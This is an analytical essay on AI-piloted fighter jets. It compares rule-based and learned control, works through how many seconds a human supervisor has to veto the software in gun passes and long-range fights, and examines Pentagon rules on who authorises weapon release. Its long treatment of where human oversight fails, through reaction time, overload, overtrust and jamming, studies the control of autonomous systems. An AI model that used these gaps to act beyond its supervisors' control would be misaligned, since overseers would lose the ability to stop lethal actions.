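# Can AI-piloted fighter jets be trusted? Decision speed, human intervention and the choice between hand-coded and learned control

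## What a fighter pilot decides, and what software can take over

An AI-piloted fighter is a combat jet in which software does some or all of the flying. Engineers can write out the rules the software follows, or they can train a neural network (a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers) by trial and error until it flies well. Both kinds of software competed in the AlphaDogfight Trials, a simulated tournament that DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, held in 2020. Since 2022, AI software has also flown real jets in mock combat. Whether anyone should trust it depends a good deal on which part of the pilot's job it has taken over, because that job involves very different kinds of decisions.

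### From detection to the gun

A one-on-one fight between jets starts long before either pilot can see the other, when a radar or infrared sensor picks up an aircraft tens of kilometres away. Combat at this distance is called beyond visual range (BVR) and is fought with long-range missiles such as the American AIM-120. The pilot has to judge distance, relative height, relative speed and the reach of both sides' missiles, while the opponent uses jamming and deception. In JAPCC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022), an analysis from a NATO-affiliated centre for air power, the Spanish fighter pilot Rafael Ichaso speculated that a human might do even worse against software in BVR combat than in a dogfight, because so much of the work is fast computation.

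Suppose both pilots fire, both turn away from the incoming missile, and both survive. Either may now leave. If neither does, the jets close until they pass each other, which is called the merge. They then enter combat within visual range (WVR), a dogfight, in which each pilot turns to get behind the other. Each is trying to reach what fighter pilots call the control zone, a position from which the aircraft behind can hold its advantage whatever the aircraft in front does. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes this zone as a rough cone stretching back from the opponent's tail, 20 degrees wide at 2,000 feet and 40 degrees wide at 4,000 feet. The team were mostly Lockheed Martin engineers, and the paper documents their own entry in the tournament.

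From there the attacker tries for a gun shot. Every weapon has a weapon engagement zone, the range and angle within which it can hit, and a gun's zone is tiny. In the tournament it was a cone 2 degrees wide in front of the nose, from 500 to 3,000 feet out, so it was only about 105 feet across at its far end. An opponent inside the cone lost health at a rate of (3,000 − d)/2,500 per second, where d is the distance in feet. The rate was 1 per second at 500 feet, half that at 1,750 feet and zero at 3,000 feet. The tournament didn't simulate bullets. A real gun attack is harder because the rounds take time to arrive, so the pilot has to aim where the target will be.

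Fewer fights get this far than films suggest. John Stillion, a former US Air Force officer at a Washington think tank, compiled data on over 1,450 air-to-air victories from 1965 on. Stillion (2015) concluded that better sensors, weapons and communications may have transformed air combat, making extreme speed and agility less valuable than before and sensors, missile load and range more so. Guns and early heat-seeking missiles had forced pilots to manoeuvre into a precise position, he explained in a talk covered by Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Constant of Air Combat*, but better missiles and airborne radar planes made this less necessary in the following decades. His data end in 2002, according to Scientific American's *Future “Top Guns” Will Be Battle Managers Flying Bigger, Slower Aircraft*, so they are weak evidence of how two modern air forces with comparable missiles and jammers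 would fight.

Much of the AI work began with the dogfight. Pope and colleagues attribute this to how pilots are trained, not to the kind of war that is likely. Human pilots have to master close-in manoeuvring before they move on to harder missions, and DARPA chose the same starting point for building trust in software.

### Four layers of decision

Keeping the aircraft stable is the fastest of the pilot's jobs and the first that pilots gave up. In a fly-by-wire jet, the stick sends requests to a computer, which works out the movements of the control surfaces many times a second. The F-16, in service since the late 1970s, is unstable by design and depends on that computer to stay controllable. As JAPCC noted, fly-by-wire systems also already overrule the pilot when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and in some out-of-control situations.

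One level up, the pilot or the software chooses a manoeuvre, such as turning harder, climbing, rolling or easing off the throttle. In a close fight, a human changes manoeuvre every few seconds. The Lockheed program worked much faster. Its networks sent stick, rudder and throttle commands 50 times per simulated second, and another network chose which of three flying styles to use 10 times a second. Those rates were design choices in one simulation and don't show that a dogfight requires ten choices a second. Automation has long handled some peacetime flying at this level, with autopilots that hold a course and systems that pull the jet up before it hits the ground, but combat manoeuvring stayed with the pilot. Pope and colleagues observed that the automated systems in service were all rule-based and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output), which they attributed to a lack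 of trust in AI.

Tactical decisions are slower still. A pilot chooses whether to fight at all, which opponent to take first, when to shoot and when to run perhaps a handful of times in an engagement. Engineers can separate these decisions from manoeuvring. In October 2026, according to ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test*, an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical orders to an uncrewed jet, and the software on board worked out how to fly it.

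Releasing a weapon is the rarest of the four decisions, since a fighter carries only a few missiles, and the only one that can't be undone. Here too, software can leave the decision to the pilot. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* describes 2025 flights of the Swedish Gripen E in which an AI agent called Centaur flew the manoeuvres of a beyond-visual-range fight and then cued the pilot to fire.

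The fastest decisions are also the ones where a single choice matters least, and machines took them over decades ago with little controversy. The decisions with the most serious consequences are slow enough, at least at long range, that a person could plausibly keep making them. Choosing manoeuvres is harder to assign, because it happens quickly and a bad choice can still make two aircraft collide or fly one into the ground. Most of the dispute about AI pilots concerns these choices and the moment when a good manoeuvre creates a brief chance to shoot.

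### Written rules and trained networks

The case of an opponent closing fast from behind shows how the methods differ. A standard response is to slow down abruptly so that the attacker overshoots, flying past and ending up in front.

With hand-coded control, a person has written that reply into the program. *A survey of air combat behavior modeling using machine learning* (Gorton, Strand and Brathen, 2024) gives a typical rule: "IF enemy in pursuit AND close, perform jink" (a jink is a sudden evasive turn). For the overshoot, the rule would end in "cut the throttle and turn hard". Programmers can arrange many such rules as a finite-state machine or a behaviour tree. A finite-state machine moves between listed situations ("attacking", "defending", "leaving") and applies a fixed response in each. A behaviour tree checks an ordered set of conditions at every time step and acts on the result.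 Conditions can also be met by degrees. In the fuzzy-logic version the survey describes, "in pursuit" and "close" each get a value between 0 and 1, and AND takes the smaller. If the opponent is in pursuit to degree 0.9 and close to degree 0.6, the rule scores 0.6, and with a threshold of 0.5 the jet cuts its throttle and turns hard.

Programmers can start from existing written guidance when they write the rules. A U.S. Air Force training manual has separate sections of about a dozen pages each on offensive manoeuvres, defensive manoeuvres and fights that begin nearly head-on. Gorton and colleagues, who work at Norway's defence research institute, call turning such knowledge into code laborious and warn that essential knowledge can get lost when a pilot's expertise is turned into a conceptual model and then into a script.

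With learned control, no programmer writes the jet's response to an attacker. The network takes in the position, speed and attitude of its own jet and the opponent's as numbers, multiplies and adds them using its internal weights, and outputs stick and throttle settings. In the Lockheed program, each flying network had a single hidden layer of 12,288 units. If an attacker is closing from behind, the output might well slow the jet, but it might also make it dive or turn into the attacker. Because no line of code corresponds to "force an overshoot", engineers have to run the network to see which it does.

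The policy is the function from what the aircraft senses to what it does next, and reinforcement learning is a method of finding a good one by trial and error. At each step of a simulated fight, the policy produces an action and a formula returns a number, the reward, which is high when things go well. Over many fights, training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where r₀ is the reward now, r₁ is the reward one step later, and γ is a factor just below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Pope and colleagues set γ to 0.99. The networks that flew the aircraft took 50 steps a second, so a reward five seconds away counted for about 8 per cent as much as one now, and they learned manoeuvres rather than long plans. The network that switched between them took only 10 steps a second, so the same reward counted for about 61 per cent as much. The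 flying networks each needed up to a month of training.

Learned control still relies heavily on human knowledge. The tournament's score rewarded only damage, so a beginner policy that never got the opponent into a 2-degree cone had nothing to learn from. The Lockheed team, with advice from fighter pilots, therefore added terms to the reward. One penalised flying too low, and another penalised getting too close behind the opponent, to discourage overshooting. The second term is the lesson of the example seen from the attacker's side, written down by a human as a score rather than an action. I think the popular contrast between human knowledge and machine discovery is overdrawn, and that the real difference is that engineers can read the behaviour in hand-coded control but only the incentive that shaped it in learned control.

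Hybrid control uses written rules for some decisions and trained networks for others. A written rule might detect that an opponent is closing from behind and switch control to a network trained for defence. Or a network might select "force an overshoot" and written formulas would fly it. The Lockheed program has two levels, but both were trained networks, so it is learned control rather than hybrid.

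### Where the human stands

Three phrases describe how much control a person keeps over the software. With a human in the loop, the software cannot act until someone approves. With a human on the loop, the software acts by itself while someone watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, nobody can approve or stop the action in time.

An autonomy researcher, an F-16 pilot and a computer scientist wrote in the magazine Aerospace America that a drone on passive surveillance might need only a human on the loop, while one carrying air-to-air missiles would need a human in the loop to approve each release. For test flights, DARPA (2026) uses "human-on-the-loop" to describe a modified F-16 in which a pilot sits in the cockpit and can take control back from the AI with a switch.

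The phrases describe a human's role in a particular decision, so they mislead when people apply them to a whole aircraft. A jet can have a human in the loop for weapon release and on the loop for manoeuvre. For stability, the human has been out of the loop for decades, since no pilot approves individual movements of the tail.

### Trust, and two claims about it

Whether a pilot program can be trusted depends on at least three questions. Can it win, or at least survive, against a competent opponent? Does it stay within limits, such as a minimum altitude, a safe distance from other aircraft and its orders? Can engineers foresee how it will fail? A program can do well on one of these and badly on another. For example, it might be excellent at dogfighting but occasionally fly into the ground, while a program that never breaks a limit may still fight too poorly to be useful.

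Foreseeing failure is the hardest of these to pin down. When Pope and colleagues moved their networks to a different type of graphics processor, identical inputs gave outputs that differed by about one part in a million. At 50 commands a second, the differences added up enough to turn some wins into losses and some losses into wins. The team suspected rounding in the hardware, and trained with rounded-off numbers to get around it. A frozen network is supposed to be as deterministic as any written rule, but these weren't quite. Ichaso raised a different worry about the same tournament. The software received exact data on its opponent without having to rely on sensors, whereas in real combat such data are hard to get and often wrong, so even a perfect record in the tournament wouldn't show how a policy behaves on bad data.

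One of the two claims that now dominate the argument about AI pilots is that a fight moves too fast for a person to intervene, so the software has to be trustworthy before take-off. Ichaso argues that a pilot's reaction time can use up the seconds in which a shot is possible. The Aerospace America article reaches a similar conclusion for a different reason. Because a data link may break at the wrong moment, it argues, some of the intelligence has to be on board. The risk of a broken link is an argument against remote piloting, but not against a pilot in the cockpit. For speed to rule out human intervention, the fast decisions must be the ones where a human veto would have helped, and there must be no slower decision earlier in the fight at which a human could have set the limits.

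The other claim is that hand-coded rules fight well enough and are easier to check, so there is no need for a neural network that nobody can interpret. Aerospace America supports part of this, reporting that many drone tasks need only preprogrammed, deterministic behaviour and no AI. But its examples are automatic take-off and landing and holding position over a target, which are very different from fighting an opponent who is trying to act in ways the program wasn't written to handle. Whether hand-coded rules are enough therefore depends on how well they need to fight, and against which opponents.

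The claims are independent, though people often treat them as one. If speed does rule out human intervention, that is, if anything, a reason to prefer readable rules to learned control, because all the checking has to happen on the ground.

By late 2026, mock dogfights flown by AI within visual range had become routine, and developers had turned to combat beyond visual range (Aviation Week, *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge*). Saab has tested its own AI agent for this kind of combat on a Gripen E (Airforce Technology, *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials*). The US Air Force has ordered two uncrewed fighters into production under its Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, and both have fired a live missile in tests (Rogoway, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons*). DARPA says many hard questions remain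 about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI.

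## How much time a human has to intervene

In December 2023, Frank Kendall, then the civilian head of the US Air Force, told a defence forum that time is the critical parameter on the battlefield and that a side that keeps a human in the loop will lose. According to the U.S. Air Force's *DAF leaders emphasize adapting AI for warfighting success*, he accepted that people could watch over the software but warned that "if you try to intervene you are going to lose". Breaking Defense (2024) noted that Kendall had said publicly for years that he worried a human operator might decide too slowly to survive against a threat under full computer control.

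A supervisor who can watch but can't usefully interfere is a spectator. Written out in full, the argument has four steps:

1. The moments that decide a fight are shorter than human reaction time.
2. A supervisor needs longer than a pilot who is already flying, because the supervisor has to notice the problem, understand it and take over.
3. A human veto therefore comes too late.
4. So the software has to earn trust before the flight.

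There is a gap before the veto comes too late. Even if decisive moments are short and supervisors are slow, it matters how early the trouble shows. A veto works only if

W > n + u + a + c

where W is the time between the first visible sign of a mistake and the point at which nobody can undo it, n is the time to notice, u the time to understand, a the time to act, and c the time for the command to reach the aircraft. Suppose those four add up to six seconds. If the software suddenly turns into the path of another jet two seconds away, the veto is hopeless. If it has been flying towards a forbidden area for a minute, the supervisor could finish a conversation first. The length of the decisive moment doesn't appear in the inequality at all.

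Chinese military researchers have also claimed that autonomous aircraft can completely outperform humans in reaction speed. Flying's *AI-Powered Pilot Dominates Human Rival in Aerial Dogfight* describes their test, in which an AI flew one small drone and a person on the ground flew another. The AI won in 90 seconds. This is weak evidence about reaction speed, because the human was flying remotely and might have lost for other reasons, such as a poor view of the fight. Ninety seconds is also long enough for a person to see that a fight is going badly.

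### Two jets flying at each other

The speed argument looks strongest in a head-on gun pass. *An AI-controlled fighter jet with the Air Force secretary onboard* (Copp, 2024) describes a mock dogfight at Edwards Air Force Base in California, with Kendall in the front seat of an F-16 flown by AI. His jet flew at more than 550 miles an hour, almost nose to nose with a human-piloted F-16, and the two came within 1,000 feet of each other.

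Suppose both jets fly straight at each other at a constant 550 miles an hour. The distance between them shrinks by about 1,610 feet per second. The gun zone in the AlphaDogfight Trials ran from 3,000 feet down to 500, and the jets would cross those 2,500 feet in about 1.55 seconds. A controller sending 50 commands a second, as the Lockheed Martin program's networks did, would send about 78 in that time. The jets would collide about a third of a second later unless one of them turned away.

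The winning program in the trials used this window. Brett Darcey, who helped build it, told the BBC's *What will future aerial dogfights look like?* that it used the head-on merge as a chance to fire its gun, which goes against accepted air-fighting doctrine.

A head-on pass is the extreme case, though. If one jet is chasing another and gaining on it by 100 miles an hour, it takes about 17 seconds to close the same 2,500 feet. The chance to fire may still last only a moment, because the target is turning and the gun's cone is so narrow, but the pursuit before it is slower and easier to follow. Most of the 78 commands would also be small corrections to keep the nose on the target, rather than choices a supervisor might want to review.

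Suppose the jets instead start 40 nautical miles apart at 40,000 feet, flying toward each other at Mach 0.9 (nine-tenths of the speed of sound). Sound travels at about 574 knots at that height in the standard atmosphere, so each jet flies at about 516 knots and they close at about 1,030 knots. They meet in about 140 seconds, some 90 times as long as the gun pass. This assumes that each side has detected the other at 40 miles and that neither turns.

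| Distance between the jets | Time until they pass at Mach 0.9 each |
|---|---|
| 40 nautical miles | 140 seconds |
| 20 nautical miles | 70 seconds |
| 10 nautical miles | 35 seconds |
| 5 nautical miles | 17 seconds |
| 3,000 feet | 1.7 seconds |

The missile's flight takes up part of this time. A missile averaging Mach 3 (a round number, not the speed of any particular weapon) and fired from 20 nautical miles would reach an opponent who kept flying towards it in about 32 seconds. An opponent who turned away would have longer. On these assumptions, a supervisor has 70 seconds before the launch and roughly half a minute after it, which is tight but much longer than in the gun pass.

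Late detection could leave a human much less time to intervene. If a stealthy opponent stays hidden until it is 10 miles away, only 35 seconds remain before the jets pass, and a missile may already be on its way. Long-range combat therefore leaves minutes only when sensors detect the opponent early. That condition still allows for many fights, since modern air combat usually happens beyond visual range, according to Semafor's *Fighter jet uses AI to better identify targets for the first time* (2026).

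### How long people take

The closest aviation evidence comes from NASA experiments on drone pilots who had to avoid other aircraft. In *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, Fern, Rorie and colleagues had twelve active-duty pilots of the RQ-4, a large surveillance drone, fly a simulated MQ-9 Reaper through busy Californian airspace from a ground station. The drone followed a planned route while the pilots answered chat messages, worked through checklists and watched for traffic. They responded to 261 alerts in total.

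On average, the pilots took 19 seconds to begin entering a manoeuvre after an alert appeared. They took 41.8 seconds to send the final version to the aircraft with a basic display, and 34.0 seconds with an advanced display that recommended manoeuvres and let them test alternatives. In the time it took to respond, the two jets at 40,000 feet would get 10 to 12 nautical miles closer to each other.

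Humans can act faster than these figures suggest. The pilots were using a mouse and keyboard, and they were supposed to tell air traffic control what they wanted to do if there was time. They told the controller in 97 per cent of encounters but did so before manoeuvring in only 65 per cent, so they sometimes manoeuvred first when a conflict looked urgent. The equipment also affected their speed. When the traffic display was built into the main map, the advanced version cut the time to enter a first manoeuvre from 17.1 seconds to 5.5. A fighter supervisor with a single stop switch would presumably need even less time to press it, though not necessarily to decide to.

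A later NASA experiment, reported in *Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016), shows what happens when the warning is short. Sixteen military drone pilots each flew four simulated missions, with six to eight encounters per mission. A pilot failed when the drone lost safe separation, which meant roughly that it was on course to pass within 4,000 feet horizontally and 450 feet vertically of another aircraft, with less than 35 seconds to go. Even a failure therefore left some distance from a collision.

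Extra warning time made little difference once there were more than 20 seconds before separation would be lost. When there were less than 20 seconds, 40 of 75 encounters ended in lost separation. Most of these were encounters with under 10 seconds of warning, where 36 of 60 lost separation, compared with 4 of 15 between 10 and 20 seconds. These numbers are small, and the warnings were usually late because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late, so the encounters with the least warning were also the hardest.

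In the 24 successes with under 10 seconds of warning, pilots had often seen the intruder coming and were ready to act as soon as the alert sounded. They had already done much of the noticing and understanding that the inequality counts. Some displays showed coloured bands moving towards the drone's current heading, which Mueller and colleagues thought especially useful for preparing the pilot. With the plainest display, which gave no guidance on where to turn, 73 per cent of warnings this late ended in lost separation, against 45 per cent with the other three displays.

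Monk (2020) reported that pilots of drones with small, lightweight sensors did worse when a short sensor range gave them less warning. Based on this work, NASA recommended a minimum range of 2.5 nautical miles so that a human in the loop would have enough time. Two jets closing at 1,030 knots cross that distance in under nine seconds.

These pilots were correcting a drone's route, not taking over from software during a hard turn. Researchers have studied sudden takeovers much more in cars. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review of driving studies, gives an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, and the averages of individual studies range from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Drivers generally respond faster when the situation is urgent and slower when they are busy with another task, especially a mentally demanding one. In earlier research cited in *Driver Takeovers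 and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026), individual drivers took from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds when nothing was urgent.

These response times show that the first step of the speed argument is slightly too strong, because an alert person might manage one response during the 1.55-second gun pass. But a person who needed the average 2.72 seconds would have to start responding when the jets were still about 7,400 feet apart to finish before they reached gun range. The times come from drivers, and a trained supervisor with a hand on the switch should respond faster than most of them.

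Even a quick response can come too late. In *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction*, 32 people supervised a partly automated car in a simulator. When the system reached its limits in a curve, all of them crossed into the oncoming lane. They took 1.18 to 1.74 seconds, about as long as the gun pass lasts, to get their hands back on the wheel and steer.

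### Surprise, overload and overtrust

Someone supervising an AI pilot has to work out what the aircraft is about to do by watching it, whereas a pilot who is flying already knows. The failures worth intervening in are also likely to be unexpected. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress* describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues in which eighteen pilots faced an aerodynamic stall, a low-level wind shear and an engine failure on take-off. When the event came as a surprise, they responded more slowly and carried out the correct procedures less well. The review also describes earlier work by Beringer and Howard on malfunctioning automation, in which pilots reacted more slowly and sometimes incorrectly, risking loss of height or disorientation.

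The supervisor may also be busy, because under the Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme the pilot directing an uncrewed jet will often be flying a fighter at the same time. Trevithick (2026), in *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones*, reported a warning from Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior Air Force acquisition officer, that the mental load on operators was already overwhelming. The number of drones each pilot will direct isn't settled, but ratios from three to eight per crewed fighter have been discussed.

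*A Detect and Avoid System in the Context of Multiple-Unmanned Aircraft Systems* reports another NASA experiment with that kind of arrangement, in civil airspace. Sixteen drone pilots controlled one, three or five aircraft at a time. With help from the alerting system, they kept a safe distance from other traffic surprisingly well, but they became drastically less efficient at their missions as the number of drones grew. This may be because people given a clear alarm can protect one vital task by neglecting the rest. A fighter pilot can't neglect other tasks as easily, because some of them are necessary for survival.

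A supervisor may also overtrust the software, seeing the warning sign in time but doing nothing because the software is usually right. For example, a supervisor trained in the accepted doctrine might see the AI point its nose at an oncoming jet and hold it there, as it does for a head-on gun shot. This could be a malfunction or the tactic that won the tournament. A supervisor who has learned to defer to the software may let a malfunction continue, while one who vetoes everything unfamiliar will block its best moves. Darcey told the BBC that a big question is how an AI pilot can explain itself afterwards on the ground, and there is even less time for an explanation during the fight.

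The more successful flights people see before they trust the software, the less they will expect it to fail, and the worse prepared they may be for a failure that testing missed. So if people rely on testing because supervisors react slowly, they can't also treat the supervisor as a full backup.

The same difference in speed has led some designers to consider letting the software override the pilot, instead of the other way around. JAPCC discussed a jet that a human flies with advice from an AI, which takes control if it detects a critical risk and calculates that it can respond faster or better. Systems that pull a jet up before it hits the ground already work this way, so the pilot no longer needs to react in time.

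### What a human can decide in advance

Kendall's warning about intervening makes most sense if intervention means taking the controls during a manoeuvre. Humans exercise much of their control over a fight earlier, before take-off or during a 140-second approach, when they can set a minimum distance from other aircraft, forbid head-on gun passes, withhold weapons or decide not to fight at all. The software can then apply those limits at its own speed.

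In the gun pass discussed earlier, the jets were more than 3 nautical miles apart ten seconds before they came within 3,000 feet of each other, and anyone could see where they were heading. A supervisor who wanted to prevent a head-on shot could have done so then, or an hour earlier on the ground, so the 1.55 seconds is only the time left to change one's mind.

Air defence has dealt with this problem for decades. Breaking Defense noted that Patriot, a ground-based missile system, and Aegis, its counterpart on warships, have long had fully automated modes for threats too fast or too numerous for people to handle. Yet an engagement lasting seconds may still leave room for a supervisor. *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show*, from the American AI-policy group ARI, observes that Aegis compresses detection and engagement into seconds while its human supervisors can still intervene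 or override.

ARI also considers the objection that making American software wait five seconds before acting would put it at a disadvantage if Chinese or Russian software didn't have to wait. It replies that American systems already work with other delays, such as slow data processing and poor communications. How much of a disadvantage the wait would be depends heavily on when it comes. Five seconds is more than three times the length of the gun pass, so a mandatory wait there would mean not shooting. In the approach from 40 miles, it would use up less than 4 per cent of the time. A uniform delay for every decision therefore looks like a bad rule, but a pause before certain long-range decisions could be only a small disadvantage.

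The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* defends a version of the speed argument that fits these numbers better than Kendall's. It applies the argument only to a specific class of decisions, where the difference in speed between attack and defence is becoming decisive, and keeps people in most others, including planning and intelligence analysis. The remaining worry is that an opponent will let the machine run the whole cycle without human approval. This worry is serious in a close fight but weaker when both sides are waiting to get within missile range, because thinking faster doesn't bring the other aircraft any closer.

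People setting limits in advance can only forbid what they have thought of, and an opponent who learns that a jet will never fly a head-on pass, or will always break off at a certain distance, can plan around it. Breaking off is also riskier in combat than in training, where both sides stop when someone calls a halt. A jet that turns away late in combat exposes its tail to an opponent who may keep shooting. Past some point, leaving is more dangerous than fighting on, and Kendall is probably right that a human who interferes at that stage will lose.

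A limit set in advance can replace a last-second human veto only for dangers that people can foresee, such as flying too close to another aircraft. If the software produces a bizarre manoeuvre once in ten thousand fights, in a situation no one tested, no one will have written a limit for it and no one will stop it in two seconds.

The term "on the loop" applies equally to a supervisor who has two minutes to intervene and one who has one second, though only the first can do much. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues that the idea of the loop was helpful for simpler, linear systems but has outlived its usefulness as systems have grown more complex, and that finding a place for humans in or on the loop offers "some comfort" that they are accountable.

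### When the link fails

A supervisor on the ground or in another aircraft has to send every instruction over a data link, which an enemy can jam. Jamming makes c infinite in the inequality, so the veto fails however large W is, even if the supervisor has the whole 140 seconds to think.

Aerospace America raised this objection to remote piloting, but a brief loss of contact matters much less during a long approach than in a dogfight. Ten seconds without contact uses up about 3 miles of a 40-mile approach, and the supervisor can then resume. In a dogfight, ten seconds without commands could easily be fatal to a jet that couldn't fly itself. Steady jamming removes this difference because contact doesn't return. There would therefore be a case for onboard software even if humans reacted instantly.

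Jamming can cut the jet off from its human supervisor, which leaves open what the jet should do next. With a human in the loop, the jet needs approval to attack, so jamming makes it hold back, which makes it less useful but not more dangerous. With a human on the loop, the jet can attack unless the human stops it, so under jamming it can still attack but the human can no longer intervene. Designers can prevent this with a rule such as "go home if contact is lost for 30 seconds", but an enemy who knows the rule can use a jammer to take the jet out of the fight.

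If jamming cuts a jet's radio link, limits loaded before take-off still apply, and a safety pilot in the cockpit of a test jet can still take over. Most of the uncrewed jets the Air Force is buying will have only the preloaded limits when the link is jammed.

### Fast rules and fast networks

If no human can usefully intervene in close combat after the merge, software has to do the flying. That software could be hand-coded or learned, because written rules also work far faster than people can. The computer that keeps an F-16 stable has used engineers' formulas for decades. The Patriot and Aegis weapon systems entered service in the 1980s, long before neural networks were trained to win dogfights.

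Verney and Vinçotte (2021), in *Human-On-the-Loop*, accept the speed argument but prefer hand-coded rules to machine learning. They agree that humans may no longer be able to apply sound judgement in missile defence or very intense combat, but say that only a "rule-based" application could then take control, for a limited time and after thorough testing and simulation. They consider real-time machine learning probably undesirable because its solutions may be unpredictable, though they leave room for it after the same kind of validation. Both are retired French Air Force officers working for Airbus, which makes combat aircraft. They are writing mainly about command decisions such as assigning forces and targets, so their preference doesn't settle who or what should control a jet in a hard turn.

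Learned control is also fast enough for the job. Engineers at Cranfield University in England, who built a dogfighting AI for BAE Systems, told the BBC that it reaches its assessments in milliseconds, runs on an ordinary laptop and could run on a phone. A human needs one or two seconds to respond, so a difference of a few milliseconds between hand-coded and learned control hardly matters.

The need for speed supports learned control only if trained networks choose better actions in the time available than written rules do. That may well be true, but it is a claim about skill, which measurements of human reaction time can't test. Speed does make misjudging the software more serious, and Kendall seems to accept this. In Military Times' *Let the AI do it* (2026), he said that AI should decide whom to kill once it does so better than a person, but that the Air Force must first be confident that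 it does, and must test that the software does exactly what it is meant to do, under specific rules.

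## Who decides to fire

Winning dogfights wouldn't show that software had met Kendall's condition of choosing whom to kill better than a person does. In the AlphaDogfight Trials, the only other aircraft was always the enemy, so a program could win every round without being able to tell a hostile jet from an allied one or an airliner.

Before firing on a distant aircraft, a pilot has to identify it. Military aircraft carry identification friend or foe (IFF) transponders, which answer a coded radio challenge. A correct reply is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but pilots can't rely on silence to identify an enemy, because the transponder may have failed and airliners don't have the military codes. Pilots therefore also look at the radar return, the flight path and reports from other aircraft.

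The pilot must also follow the rules of engagement, the orders on when a force may shoot. One set might let pilots attack any aircraft that a controller has declared hostile, while another might make them wait until the aircraft attacks. The law of armed conflict applies whatever the orders. Attackers must do everything feasible to check that a target is military, must not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage they expect, and must not shoot at aircrew parachuting from an aircraft in distress.

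In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people aboard. Better aim would not have prevented this error in identifying the target.

### Approving a shot, a target or a class of targets

Suppose four enemy jets are approaching an uncrewed jet whose operator is in another aircraft. The operator could require the software to request approval before each shot, then wait in a firing position for the answer. Or the operator could approve all four jets as targets and let the software choose the order and timing of the attacks. The operator could also approve a class of targets within a set area and time, such as any aircraft of a certain enemy type inside a given box of airspace for the next 20 minutes.

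The human's information gets older as the approval gets broader. An operator who approves each shot is judging the current situation. One who approves a specific target may be relying on information about that aircraft that is a minute or two old. One who approves a class of targets may never have seen the aircraft that the missile hits. At 516 knots, the speed in the earlier long-range example, a jet covers 172 nautical miles in 20 minutes. An allied jet that was far outside the box when the operator approved the class could be in the middle of it by the end of that time, and the software would have to recognise it without human help.

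Jamming widens the difference between approving a specific target and approving a class of targets. A jet that loses contact can still attack only the specific target a human approved, whereas a jet with approval for a class can keep finding new targets that no human has considered. A commander might want a jet that can keep fighting without contact, but others object to letting it choose targets on its own.

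Within a single attack, a human can be in the loop for choosing the target but not for releasing the weapon. For example, the operator may approve the four jets as targets and let the software decide when to fire.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy on the subject is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It classifies weapons by who selects the target:

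- A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to attack only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.
- An autonomous weapon, once someone has activated it, can select and attack targets without further human input.
- An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an attack before it does unacceptable damage.

A weapon is semi-autonomous under these definitions whether the operator approves each shot or only the target. The software may find, track and rank targets and time the shot, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. A particular flight of enemy aircraft counts as a specific target group but a type of aircraft doesn't, so a jet that attacks any aircraft of one type within a defined area is an autonomous weapon.

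The boundary is less clear once the targets move. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* describes a hypothetical drone swarm sent to attack a particular tank formation that aerial reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes before launch. By the time the swarm arrives, the formation has scattered, and it is uncertain whether the swarm may hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to it. Four jets can scatter far faster than tanks, and after the first missiles they may be mixed up with friendly aircraft. If an operator approved an attack on the four jets at 40 miles, it is unclear whether that approval covers whatever aircraft the software later identifies as the fourth.

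Whatever the category, designers must allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises the US Congress, this requires broad human involvement: a human must decide how, when, where and why to use the weapon, which may then operate autonomously. It doesn't promise that a human will approve every shot, though people often read it that way. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) states explicitly that US policy doesn't prohibit developing or using lethal autonomous weapons, although New Atlas' *US Air Force makes its first wingman drone missile launch* reported that standard US combat protocol forbids autonomous weapon release.

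The policy requires two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff to approve most autonomous weapons before formal development. A slightly different group of three must approve them again before they enter service. A substantial change to the algorithms or the intended targets can require a new review. Semi-autonomous weapons don't need these approvals. Some operator-supervised weapons are also exempt, if they defend bases, crewed vehicles or drones by attacking equipment rather than people.

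The definition of an operator-supervised weapon assumes that the operator can stop an attack in time. An operator usually couldn't do that in the head-on gun pass, where the jets cross the whole gun zone in about a second and a half. On a natural reading, a jet that chose its own targets in such a fight would be fully autonomous even with someone watching, and would need senior approval. A developer therefore can't argue both that the fight is too fast for people and that a supervisor exempts the weapon from that approval.

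All the weapons, exempt or not, must go through realistic testing against opponents who adapt. If they can't complete an attack within the time and area the commander intended, they must stop or request the operator's input. The deputy defence secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) and a Harvard law clinic criticised the policy because it didn't bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has used armed drones. They also wanted transparent reviews and limits on waivers.

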